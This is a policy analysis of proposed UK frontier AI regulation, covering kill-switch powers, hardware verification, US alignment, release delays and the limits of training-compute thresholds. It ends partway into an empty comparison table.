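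The government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), ministers argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere or if others developed the same thing abroad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had some sympathy with this argument. Monitor's Slovenian article *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that he thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers.

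This is a good answer for a model running in Texas, which would keep working whatever happened to data centres in Britain, but a weaker one for an attack launched from a British data centre. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, gave such an attack as an example of when the power would be useful. Cutting off the data centre's electricity would at least stop that copy of the system, even if its owner could start another abroad.

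The Lords defeated the government twice on the bill in October, but on other matters. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that peers voted for regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security.

ControlAI's draft bill has a different emergency power. If one of an AI system's precursor skills was approaching a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order the system's developer or operator to stop using particular computing resources for up to six months, renewable, even if nobody had broken the law. A data centre that only rented out the chips would probably not receive an order. Such an order is more precise than shutting down a building, but it depends on the developer or operator obeying.

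### Checking what the chips did

The government took a small step towards a different kind of monitoring on 12 October 2026, when Narayan told Parliament that reducing the risks of AI may increasingly depend on independent checks of important claims about how developers build and run their systems. He said the government would "explore" how British expertise in hardware could help, but gave no budget or timetable and proposed no legal duty to use the results.

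The largest gap in a customer register is that it records who has the chips but not what they do with them. Hardware could fill this gap. A secure component in each server could record the work done and sign the record with a cryptographic key, so that an inspector can tell if anyone has altered it. Another method is to measure the traffic between chips, because thousands of chips training one model together have to exchange data constantly, while chips answering separate users' questions can work in much smaller groups.

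If the Leeds company said that it had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP for training and the rest for customers, an inspector could check this against the signed records. The company would not have to hand over its model or training data, which would make the check more acceptable to developers worried about their secrets. But the records would not show whether the model was dangerous, and someone with physical access to the servers might find a way to tamper with them.

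The verification technology would be most useful outside Britain. Burnham's proposed guardrails include independent checks on developers, and governments are more likely to accept such checks if they can trust the results without revealing their companies' technology. But foreign companies design and install most of the relevant chips, and the British technology could verify what those chips had done only if their owners, or the owners' governments, agreed to use it.

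## The case for waiting: alignment with the United States and access to models

Ministers also argue against a British frontier AI law because Britain depends on foreign companies for its most advanced models. They fear that these companies would respond to new legal duties by releasing models in Britain late or not at all.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that the "challenge" would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He described much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China. In his view, proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

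Losing access could also make Britain less safe. Reynolds argued that a law meant to slow AI down might leave the country without the technology it needs to deal with AI's risks, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Smith gives an example in her UnHerd article on the cyber security bill. In October, researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. If British security teams had to wait for a model that attackers elsewhere could already use, even a few weeks' delay could be damaging.

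Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is wrong if he meant it literally, since California, a US state, has passed one. He may have meant that no country acting alone could slow the development of AI, which is much easier to defend because a British Act could not stop a training run in Texas. But Labour's original promise was less ambitious than that. A duty to publish safety plans or report incidents wouldn't stop anyone training a model, and a country can impose it on companies that sell there.

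The day before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told a conference in Doha that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before selling them. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. An international norm could achieve that without a British statute, so her position doesn't directly contradict Reynolds's, but it weakens the argument that compulsory testing is bad for security.

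AI minister Kanishka Narayan has a different reason for refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argues that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain anyway. Breese reported that, besides his claim about copyright law, he said the country lacks the energy and data centres. The copyright point is weak because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. In the best-known British case, Getty Images dropped its claim over training an image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

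Even if Narayan were right on both points, he would only have shown that Britain doesn't need to regulate training at home. The promised bill was mainly about models that foreign companies train abroad and sell to British customers.

### International agreement first

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to settle common principles before Britain legislates further. He hopes the G20 will agree his "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, and AISI will publish technical proposals before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter reported that he had already discussed the plan with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

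There are sensible reasons to wait for a shared definition of a frontier model. If 20 countries each wrote their own, developers would have to follow 20 sets of rules, and the strictest countries might get new models last. A shared definition would avoid most of that problem and make it harder for a developer to punish one country for regulating.

The plan's weakness is that it depends on the American government, which prefers to let companies regulate themselves. If the United States refused, the other members could still agree on a compact, just as they adopted a declaration at the November 2025 Johannesburg summit, which the United States did not attend. But most frontier developers are based in the United States, so a compact without it would leave Britain with much the same problem as now.

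The timetable is also slow. If a bill followed the summit in early 2028 and took a year to pass, its duties would begin in early 2029, a few months before the last possible date for the next general election. If compute grew fourfold a year, the largest training runs would by then use about 20 times as much as today's. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit and that the cyber security bill doesn't fully deal with AI, but he gave no date for a dedicated law.

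In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with obligations proportionate to the risks of each system. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

### How the United States came to influence the bill

The connection between the bill and American policy goes back to February 2025, when Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, which about 60 other countries signed. The British government said this was because the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. It did not say it was following the United States. At the same summit the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europeans against excessive regulation of AI.

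Later that month the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour figures, reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill to align with the Trump administration. In public, the government still said it would legislate.

In June 2025, Peter Kyle decided to widen the bill to cover copyright, which delayed it again. Domestic politics plausibly explains the decision. Peers had just spent weeks holding up a separate data bill because they wanted to protect artists and writers from AI companies, and ministers could address that dispute in a wider AI bill. American pressure may have contributed, but the decision is weak evidence of it.

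The two governments then signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. They promised to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, favoured "pro-innovation" AI policy, and supported joint work between AISI and its American counterpart. The agreement wasn't legally binding and didn't prevent Britain from passing a frontier AI law. But the British government had just celebrated the deal, so it had an obvious reason to avoid conflict with American developers. In December, the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the deal in a trade dispute, so the Americans were willing to link technology cooperation to other British rules.

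Ministers' public statements therefore show that Britain moved closer to the American position while the bill was delayed, but the usual claim that this alignment caused the delay came mostly from anonymous sources. Reynolds's interview partly changed this, because a cabinet minister now says openly that fear of losing American and other foreign models is a reason not to legislate. He did not say that the White House had threatened anything. The more specific fear that a new regulator would end AISI's early access to models again comes from unnamed officials, quoted in the Guardian on the same day.

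### What Britain would be aligning with

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. By the end of 2025, more than 28 states had passed AI laws, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Federal policy on frontier models is almost entirely voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed in 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review before release and rejected compulsory licences. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. When technology executives called for regulation in September, neither Trump nor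 Congress was in a hurry to respond, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

Trump instead signed an accord with the companies at the White House on 29 September. The other signatories included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Each company would introduce strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accept in the text that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

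Alignment with the United States could mean either having a frontier AI law or not having one, depending on whether Britain follows California or the federal government. Aligning with current federal policy would mean having no binding law, and so no need for a compute threshold. Britain already has roughly that arrangement, since developers voluntarily let AISI test their models. Aligning with California would mean adopting a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

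Federal policy may also change soon. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain, but think the result could lead to a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. A strict federal law is possible before Trump's term ends in January 2029, but it would need his support or many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

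### If Washington adopted Amodei's plan

Some of the companies Britain fears offending are asking for regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes politicians as slow-moving. He wanted Trump's executive order to go further and require testing for risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

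Anthropic's proposal for Congress that month would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, Quartz (2026) reported. This combines a compute threshold with the kind of company test that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. The company in Leeds would exceed the compute threshold by a factor of 12, but it would still be exempt unless it also exceeded one of the financial thresholds.

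Amodei has since gone further, with a new plan that includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The government could block dangerous training or releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

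If Congress passed this plan, alignment with the United States would become an argument for a British law, though Britain could copy only some of the plan. It could require risk assessments and audits from any company that sold a frontier model to British customers. It could not block training in Texas, and it could not easily check whether engineers in San Francisco had waited 60 days before using a model in their own research. Evaluators could work inside an American laboratory only if the company or the American government let them in. For those parts, Britain would have to rely on American enforcement and ask to see the results.

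*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping its regulation for its own benefit. A large developer can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a small rival, and a compulsory wait could protect whichever developer is ahead when it begins.

The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help to write rules that also bind its competitors. The financial limits in its June proposal partly address Sacks's objection, because they would spare start-ups and put the burden on Anthropic and companies of similar size. They don't help a company that is about to grow past them, such as a developer with $490 million in AI revenue, which would reach the limit with another $10 million. Still, the rules could reduce risk even if the companies that proposed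 them benefited.

Sacks's remark matters for Britain because it suggests that the White House may oppose a British law even if leading laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI support it.

### GovAI's study of delayed releases

The best evidence on whether regulation delays access to models comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026). The researchers compared when 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from June 2018 to May 2026, became available in the United States, the EU and the UK. Where a model arrived late or not at all in the EU or the UK, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

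The researchers found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK (about 26) and 11% in the EU (about 41). They report 68 cases in total, so they appear to count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places.

The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The remaining three have neither label. The published summary doesn't split the causes between Britain and the EU, but even if all 12 cases not attributed mainly to regulation were British, regulation would still be the main cause of about 14 of Britain's 26. It is therefore fair to conclude that British rules have sometimes delayed models.

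The rules responsible for the delays were mostly about data protection. Companies train models on text and pictures that include personal information, and they were often unsure whether European and British law allowed this. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have had more trouble than those that handle only text. The UK had no frontier AI law during the study, so such a law can't have caused any of the British delays.

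The effect on the most capable models was small. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, though European developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta delayed the largest share of its releases, about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed a public release in either place.

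Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that "regulatory friction" already delays British access and that new powers over AI companies could make things worse. The first claim is correct, but the second doesn't follow from the figure, because privacy rules and frontier safety rules create different problems for developers. Privacy law can make it uncertain whether a company may use its training data at all, while a duty to publish a safety plan adds some paperwork without restricting the use of that data.

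The comparison between Britain and the EU is more useful for predicting a new law's effects. Both had broadly the same data protection law, yet the EU had about 50% more delays. GovAI attributes the gap to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to language models. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, reaches a similar conclusion from the case of Meta, which got a quick answer from the British authorities about training its AI while European authorities contradicted one another. A frontier AI law with the same threshold could therefore cause few or many delays, depending on how promptly the regulator answered questions.

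The EU's AI Act is the closest thing in the study to the law Labour promised, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it had delayed any release. This is encouraging, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, also noted the researchers' caution on this point. Companies may behave differently now that they can be fined.

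Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company held back a product. A company that blames regulation may be telling the truth, covering for a model that wasn't ready, or trying to influence legislators. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe technology companies delay launches to make a political point. If they are right, a count of delays blamed on regulation overstates how many delays compliance required. But customers would still have to wait, and a British minister would have to take that into account.

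John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI regulation (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). This view supports passing a careful law at least as well as it supports having no law.

### Losing access without a British law

American export controls caused the largest interruptions to model access in 2026. They led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which it had released to the public, and Mythos, which it had offered only to selected organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports that the June withdrawal affected British users like everyone else. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

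The second interruption concerned models not yet on sale. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them, on the grounds that both were "American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the administration reversed the decision in October after private lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work.

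Britain had no frontier AI law in either case, so the decision to wait did not protect its access. Ministers could reply that these events strengthen their argument, because they show how quickly the US government can cut Britain off, and a new law might give it another reason to do so. Narayan's lobbying might also have failed if the two governments had been arguing about a British AI Act at the time. Ministers could reasonably worry about this, although no one can test it.

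If Britain lost access to American models, it could not easily replace them. *Sovereign by necessity* puts the country's public AI capacity at about 21 exaFLOPS, or 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Running at 40% of that speed, all of it would take about 138 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, leaving none for other researchers. Most of the capacity is in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The paper concludes that Britain's spending buys useful things, such as the capacity to run and evaluate models, but not guaranteed access to American ones.

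### How a British law could apply to a foreign developer

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is legally right, and Parliament regularly regulates foreign companies through their British business. The Online Safety Act covers services with a significant number of British users wherever the provider is based, and the Competition and Markets Authority has designated Google under the 2024 digital markets Act.

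A frontier AI Act could work in the same way. It would impose duties on any developer that made a model above the threshold available to customers in the UK, wherever the model was trained. The Act would have to cover indirect sales too, because many British organisations get their AI through other companies' software or through cloud services. Otherwise a developer could avoid the duties by selling only to an American reseller. The Act could also require each developer to appoint a representative in Britain for the regulator to contact.

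Enforcement would be easiest against companies with British staff and property. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A company without staff or property in Britain can more easily ignore a fine. When Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, the site's lawyers said it would not pay. The regulator's last resort against such a company would be to stop it from selling to British customers, which would cause the loss of access that Reynolds wants to avoid.

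Byrne's argument therefore depends on how burdensome the terms would be. Suppose an American developer makes $200 million a year in profit from British customers. It would be foolish to leave to avoid paperwork that cost $10 million. But it might well leave if a British rule forced it to hand over its most valuable secrets or change a model that it sells worldwide.

Compulsory testing before release could delay a model's arrival in Britain. Suppose British law required 60 days of independent tests and each new model stayed competitive for six months. A developer that started the tests only when it launched in America would lose a third of that time in Britain. It could avoid the delay by starting earlier, but then it would have to show an unfinished model to foreign testers or postpone its American launch. Reynolds's warning is most convincing for this kind of duty, and much less so for a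 duty to notify the regulator of a large training run, which wouldn't delay the release.

A sales-based law also has a gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer in China that gives away its model may have no British customers to lose. Parliament could regulate British companies that offer the model as a service, but it would have little influence over the developer.

### Would a copied threshold add much burden?

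*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that companies may leave the UK market if Britain imposes requirements that they don't already meet. One compromise is to require what they already do elsewhere, and the paper recommends that Britain align its rules with the voluntary commitments from the Seoul summit and the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems.

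California and the EU already require much of what Labour promised. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the risks of new frontier models on release and report critical safety incidents. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that sells in both markets has already hired the staff and written most of the documents it would need to comply with a similar UK law.

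But a British law could cover quite different companies depending on whose threshold it copied. The table applies three tests to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and to the company in Leeds, assuming the company's sales and research budget are below the financial limits.

| Test copied into British law | Leeds company (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| California: more than 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | In scope, with lighter duties | Out of scope |
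| EU: more than 10^25 FLOP | In scope | In scope |
| Anthropic's June proposal: more than 10^25 FLOP plus a revenue or spending test | Out of scope | In scope |

The Californian test is the least likely to annoy American developers, because it covers fewer models and any company that meets it already has duties at home. The European test would cover more models, but the developers of most of them already have duties if they sell in the EU.

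The Leeds company would have the strongest grounds for complaint. If it sold only in Britain, it would not have prepared documents for California or Brussels, so it would have to pay the full cost of compliance. A threshold copied from abroad to satisfy American companies could therefore burden a British start-up more than OpenAI. Adding Anthropic's financial limits would remove this problem, but it would also exempt the only British-based frontier developer in the example.

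Copying a compute threshold would save less work if Britain counted training compute differently. Suppose a developer's main training run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later reinforcement learning used another 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed a threshold of 10^26, but the main run alone would not. To keep the burden low, Parliament would also have to copy the counting rules and let the regulator accept a report written for California or the EU if it covered the same risks.

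A developer would still have one more regulator to answer to and one more possible fine, and British officials might interpret the same words more strictly than Californian officials do. The delays under data protection law show that this can matter. But for a company that already complies elsewhere, the reporting and transparency duties would probably add little cost compared with losing its British customers.

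The American government might object even if the companies didn't. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the case for caution would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. In September 2026 the White House objected to voluntary British tests that developers had agreed to, so it could plausibly object to a compulsory British report that duplicated a Californian one. Copying a foreign threshold would lower developers' compliance costs, but ministers would still have to negotiate with Washington.

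## How well training compute identifies the models of concern

Britain would be assuming that a compute threshold catches the models that matter and few others, whether it copied California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP or the EU's 10^25. Half of those who answered the question on compute in the government's 2023 consultation doubted this. They had little evidence, because developers mostly kept their compute figures secret. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their figures, which weaken the case for a threshold of 10^26.

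### From compute to risk

A language model's "loss" measures how badly it guesses the next token of a text, and it falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Around 2020 researchers including Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. These curves are the scaling laws that developers use to make forecasts. A well-known version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is:

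loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a loss of about 1.82. With a tenth of the compute, and parameters and tokens cut by the same factor, it gives 1.87. With ten times the compute, it gives 1.78. Hoffmann's team worked with much smaller models, so these values are rough, but they show that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a bit less than the one before.

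The pattern seems to be holding. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites OpenAI's newly published measurements as evidence that the company's models still gain from pre-training, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text.

A scaling law predicts only loss, but legislators care about harm. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI, describes how compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. The relationship between loss and capabilities is uneven because a model can improve steadily at predicting text and then suddenly become able to do a task it had always failed. Risk also depends on much besides the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how good the defences are.

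Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, which is high, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51. Compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, but Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

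They still defend compute because a first filter needs other qualities too. Besides being known in advance, compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. It is also hard to manipulate, since a developer that uses less compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. And because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold excludes most small companies.

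Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her description of the link between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that hard-coded thresholds were shortsighted and would probably not reduce the danger. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant problems but lacked nuance about what a threshold is for. A threshold that only triggers notice and testing doesn't have to measure risk precisely.

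Using compute only as an initial filter is a good answer to the complaint that it is crude, but a weaker one to the complaint that its meaning keeps changing. A filter can let harmless models through to further testing, but it fails if dangerous models never reach the tests. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but Hooker's description of that link as "rapidly changing" has proved more accurate.

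In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) say the UK's frontier AI bill could use a compute threshold. They argue that better drafting can close some of the gaps in such thresholds. There are four large gaps, and drafting helps with some much more than others.

### More efficient algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and in 2023 the government cited a yearly halving in the amount needed.

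On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. The models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also said that relying on a 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face security incident outside regulation.

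The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, having used more than 10^26. If so, a threshold at that level would still catch the models that worry people most. It would miss several others that were among the best in the world when they came out.

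The obvious remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, and McCandlish expects this to affect his company more than most because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But the threshold would have to keep falling, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how fast. The disclosure surprised people who follow the industry closely, so a British regulator relying on public estimates would probably have set the wrong threshold too.

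A different measure, "effective compute", would adjust for the efficiency of training methods. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of a chosen base year would count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler say that effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute but is much harder to measure. The developer would have to estimate how much worse its model would have been with the base year's methods, and a company that wanted to stay below the threshold would have an incentive to understate its efficiency gains.

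### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without its developer paying for the teacher's training.

In its January 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, reported that it had further trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47% when the researchers instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning.

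Distillation added very little to the model's training compute. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model on 18 trillion tokens. If the distillation examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is an assumption, one pass through them would take 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, adding about 0.02% to the total.

Counting the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, as the EU's AI Act suggests, would add too little to solve this problem. A model needs only about two operations per active parameter to produce a token. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so it would have needed about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to write those examples.

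The law could go further and count the compute used to train the teacher model. Then any student of a very large model would be in scope, including a university's small model trained on a few thousand chatbot answers. Its developer might not be able to find out how much compute the teacher used. Neither a lower compute threshold nor a wider definition works well for distillation, so distilled models need to be tested for what they can do. The regulator could at least require large developers to report when they distil their own models, since those students are the most likely to be dangerous.

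### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that compute thresholds count only pre-training. They wrote that training after pre-training usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. They acknowledged that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but wanted regulators to allow for this when setting the threshold.

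Four months after their paper, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a "reasoning" model that had been taught by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. o1 made the question of what to count far more important. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports several OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined performance score that GovAI used in its study of delayed releases. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pre-training losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140.

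OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the score rose by 22 points in 11 months with practically no change in pre-training loss. The best score on the index usually rises by about 16.6 points a year. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes the index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

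A law could count the compute used in every stage of training, as the EU's does. This is worth doing because a developer could otherwise move work into a stage that didn't count. But it is not enough by itself, because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability per FLOP. McCandlish's figures for Claude already included post-training, and most of the models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

The threshold would therefore have to fall as well. If later training is worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, a threshold meant to catch models as capable as a 2023-style model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have to be between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is within that range.

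### Extra computation in use

Running a trained model is called inference. Using more compute for inference, by having the model reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best, can improve its performance without changing its training compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using more computation at inference threatens the whole strategy of training thresholds, because a model below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it. He thinks a model of GPT-4's standard might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase, since inference methods tend to stop helping at some point and researchers then need time to find better ones. But he also reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase.

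Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing capacity could therefore support considerably more agent work than a year earlier.

If inference counted towards the threshold, a model's total would depend on how people use it. Suppose the company in Leeds finishes its planned model, which has 1 trillion parameters and uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to produce each token. One customer asks for a short answer of 1,000 tokens, and another lets the model reason for 10 million tokens about how to get into a computer network. The second request uses 10,000 times as much compute as the first, and the company could not have known in January that it would receive either. If the law instead added up all customers' use, a popular homework helper would count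 as more dangerous than a hacking tool used only by its owner.

Ord suggests that a two-part threshold might keep compute criteria workable. The law would cover all systems above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and some systems above a smaller figure. The smaller figure would make most sense as the threshold for models designed to reason at length, since a developer knows before training whether it is building one. The regulator would still have to test any model near the threshold with at least as much inference as a determined attacker could afford.

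### How many models will pass

Lowering the threshold would bring more models into scope, but the number in scope would grow even with a fixed threshold as training became cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024, using optimistic rental prices, and noted that computing performance per dollar had been doubling every 2.1 years. If that continued, the same run would cost about $19 million in 2028.

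Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. In these forecasts, each year adds more models than the year before, whereas a threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number each year.

Epoch AI expects somewhat faster growth in the number of models above 10^26 than Kumar and Manning do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its records with an estimated training compute above 10^26. Its median projection was about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A constant rate of growth between the last two dates would give a little over 100 at the end of 2028, compared with Kumar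 and Manning's 81. That difference is small given the uncertainty in Epoch's projection, which ranges from about 10 to 80 models for the start of 2027 alone.

The counts also measure different things. Epoch includes only notable models and treats all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model. A law that counted each version separately could cover several times as many models.

Both forecasts date from the first half of 2025, before Anthropic's disclosure. If outsiders also overestimated other developers' compute, fewer models have passed 10^26 than the forecasters expected. That would reduce the regulator's workload, but it would also mean that capable models were falling below the threshold.

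Kumar and Manning forecast that cutting the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, would only about double the number of models in scope by the end of 2028. That favours the lower threshold, and the extra burden would be modest if the first duty is just to notify the regulator. But 165 models is far more than the "handful of companies" in Labour's manifesto would suggest, even allowing for companies with several models each.

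### Three tests on six developers

The table illustrates these errors by applying three tests to real companies: a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP; a score of at least 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, used as a proxy for a capability test; and the financial part of Anthropic's June proposal, which covers developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. It includes only models whose compute or score is at least partly known, so several are not their developers' latest.

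| Developer and model | Training compute | Above 10^26? | Scores 140 or more? | Large company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
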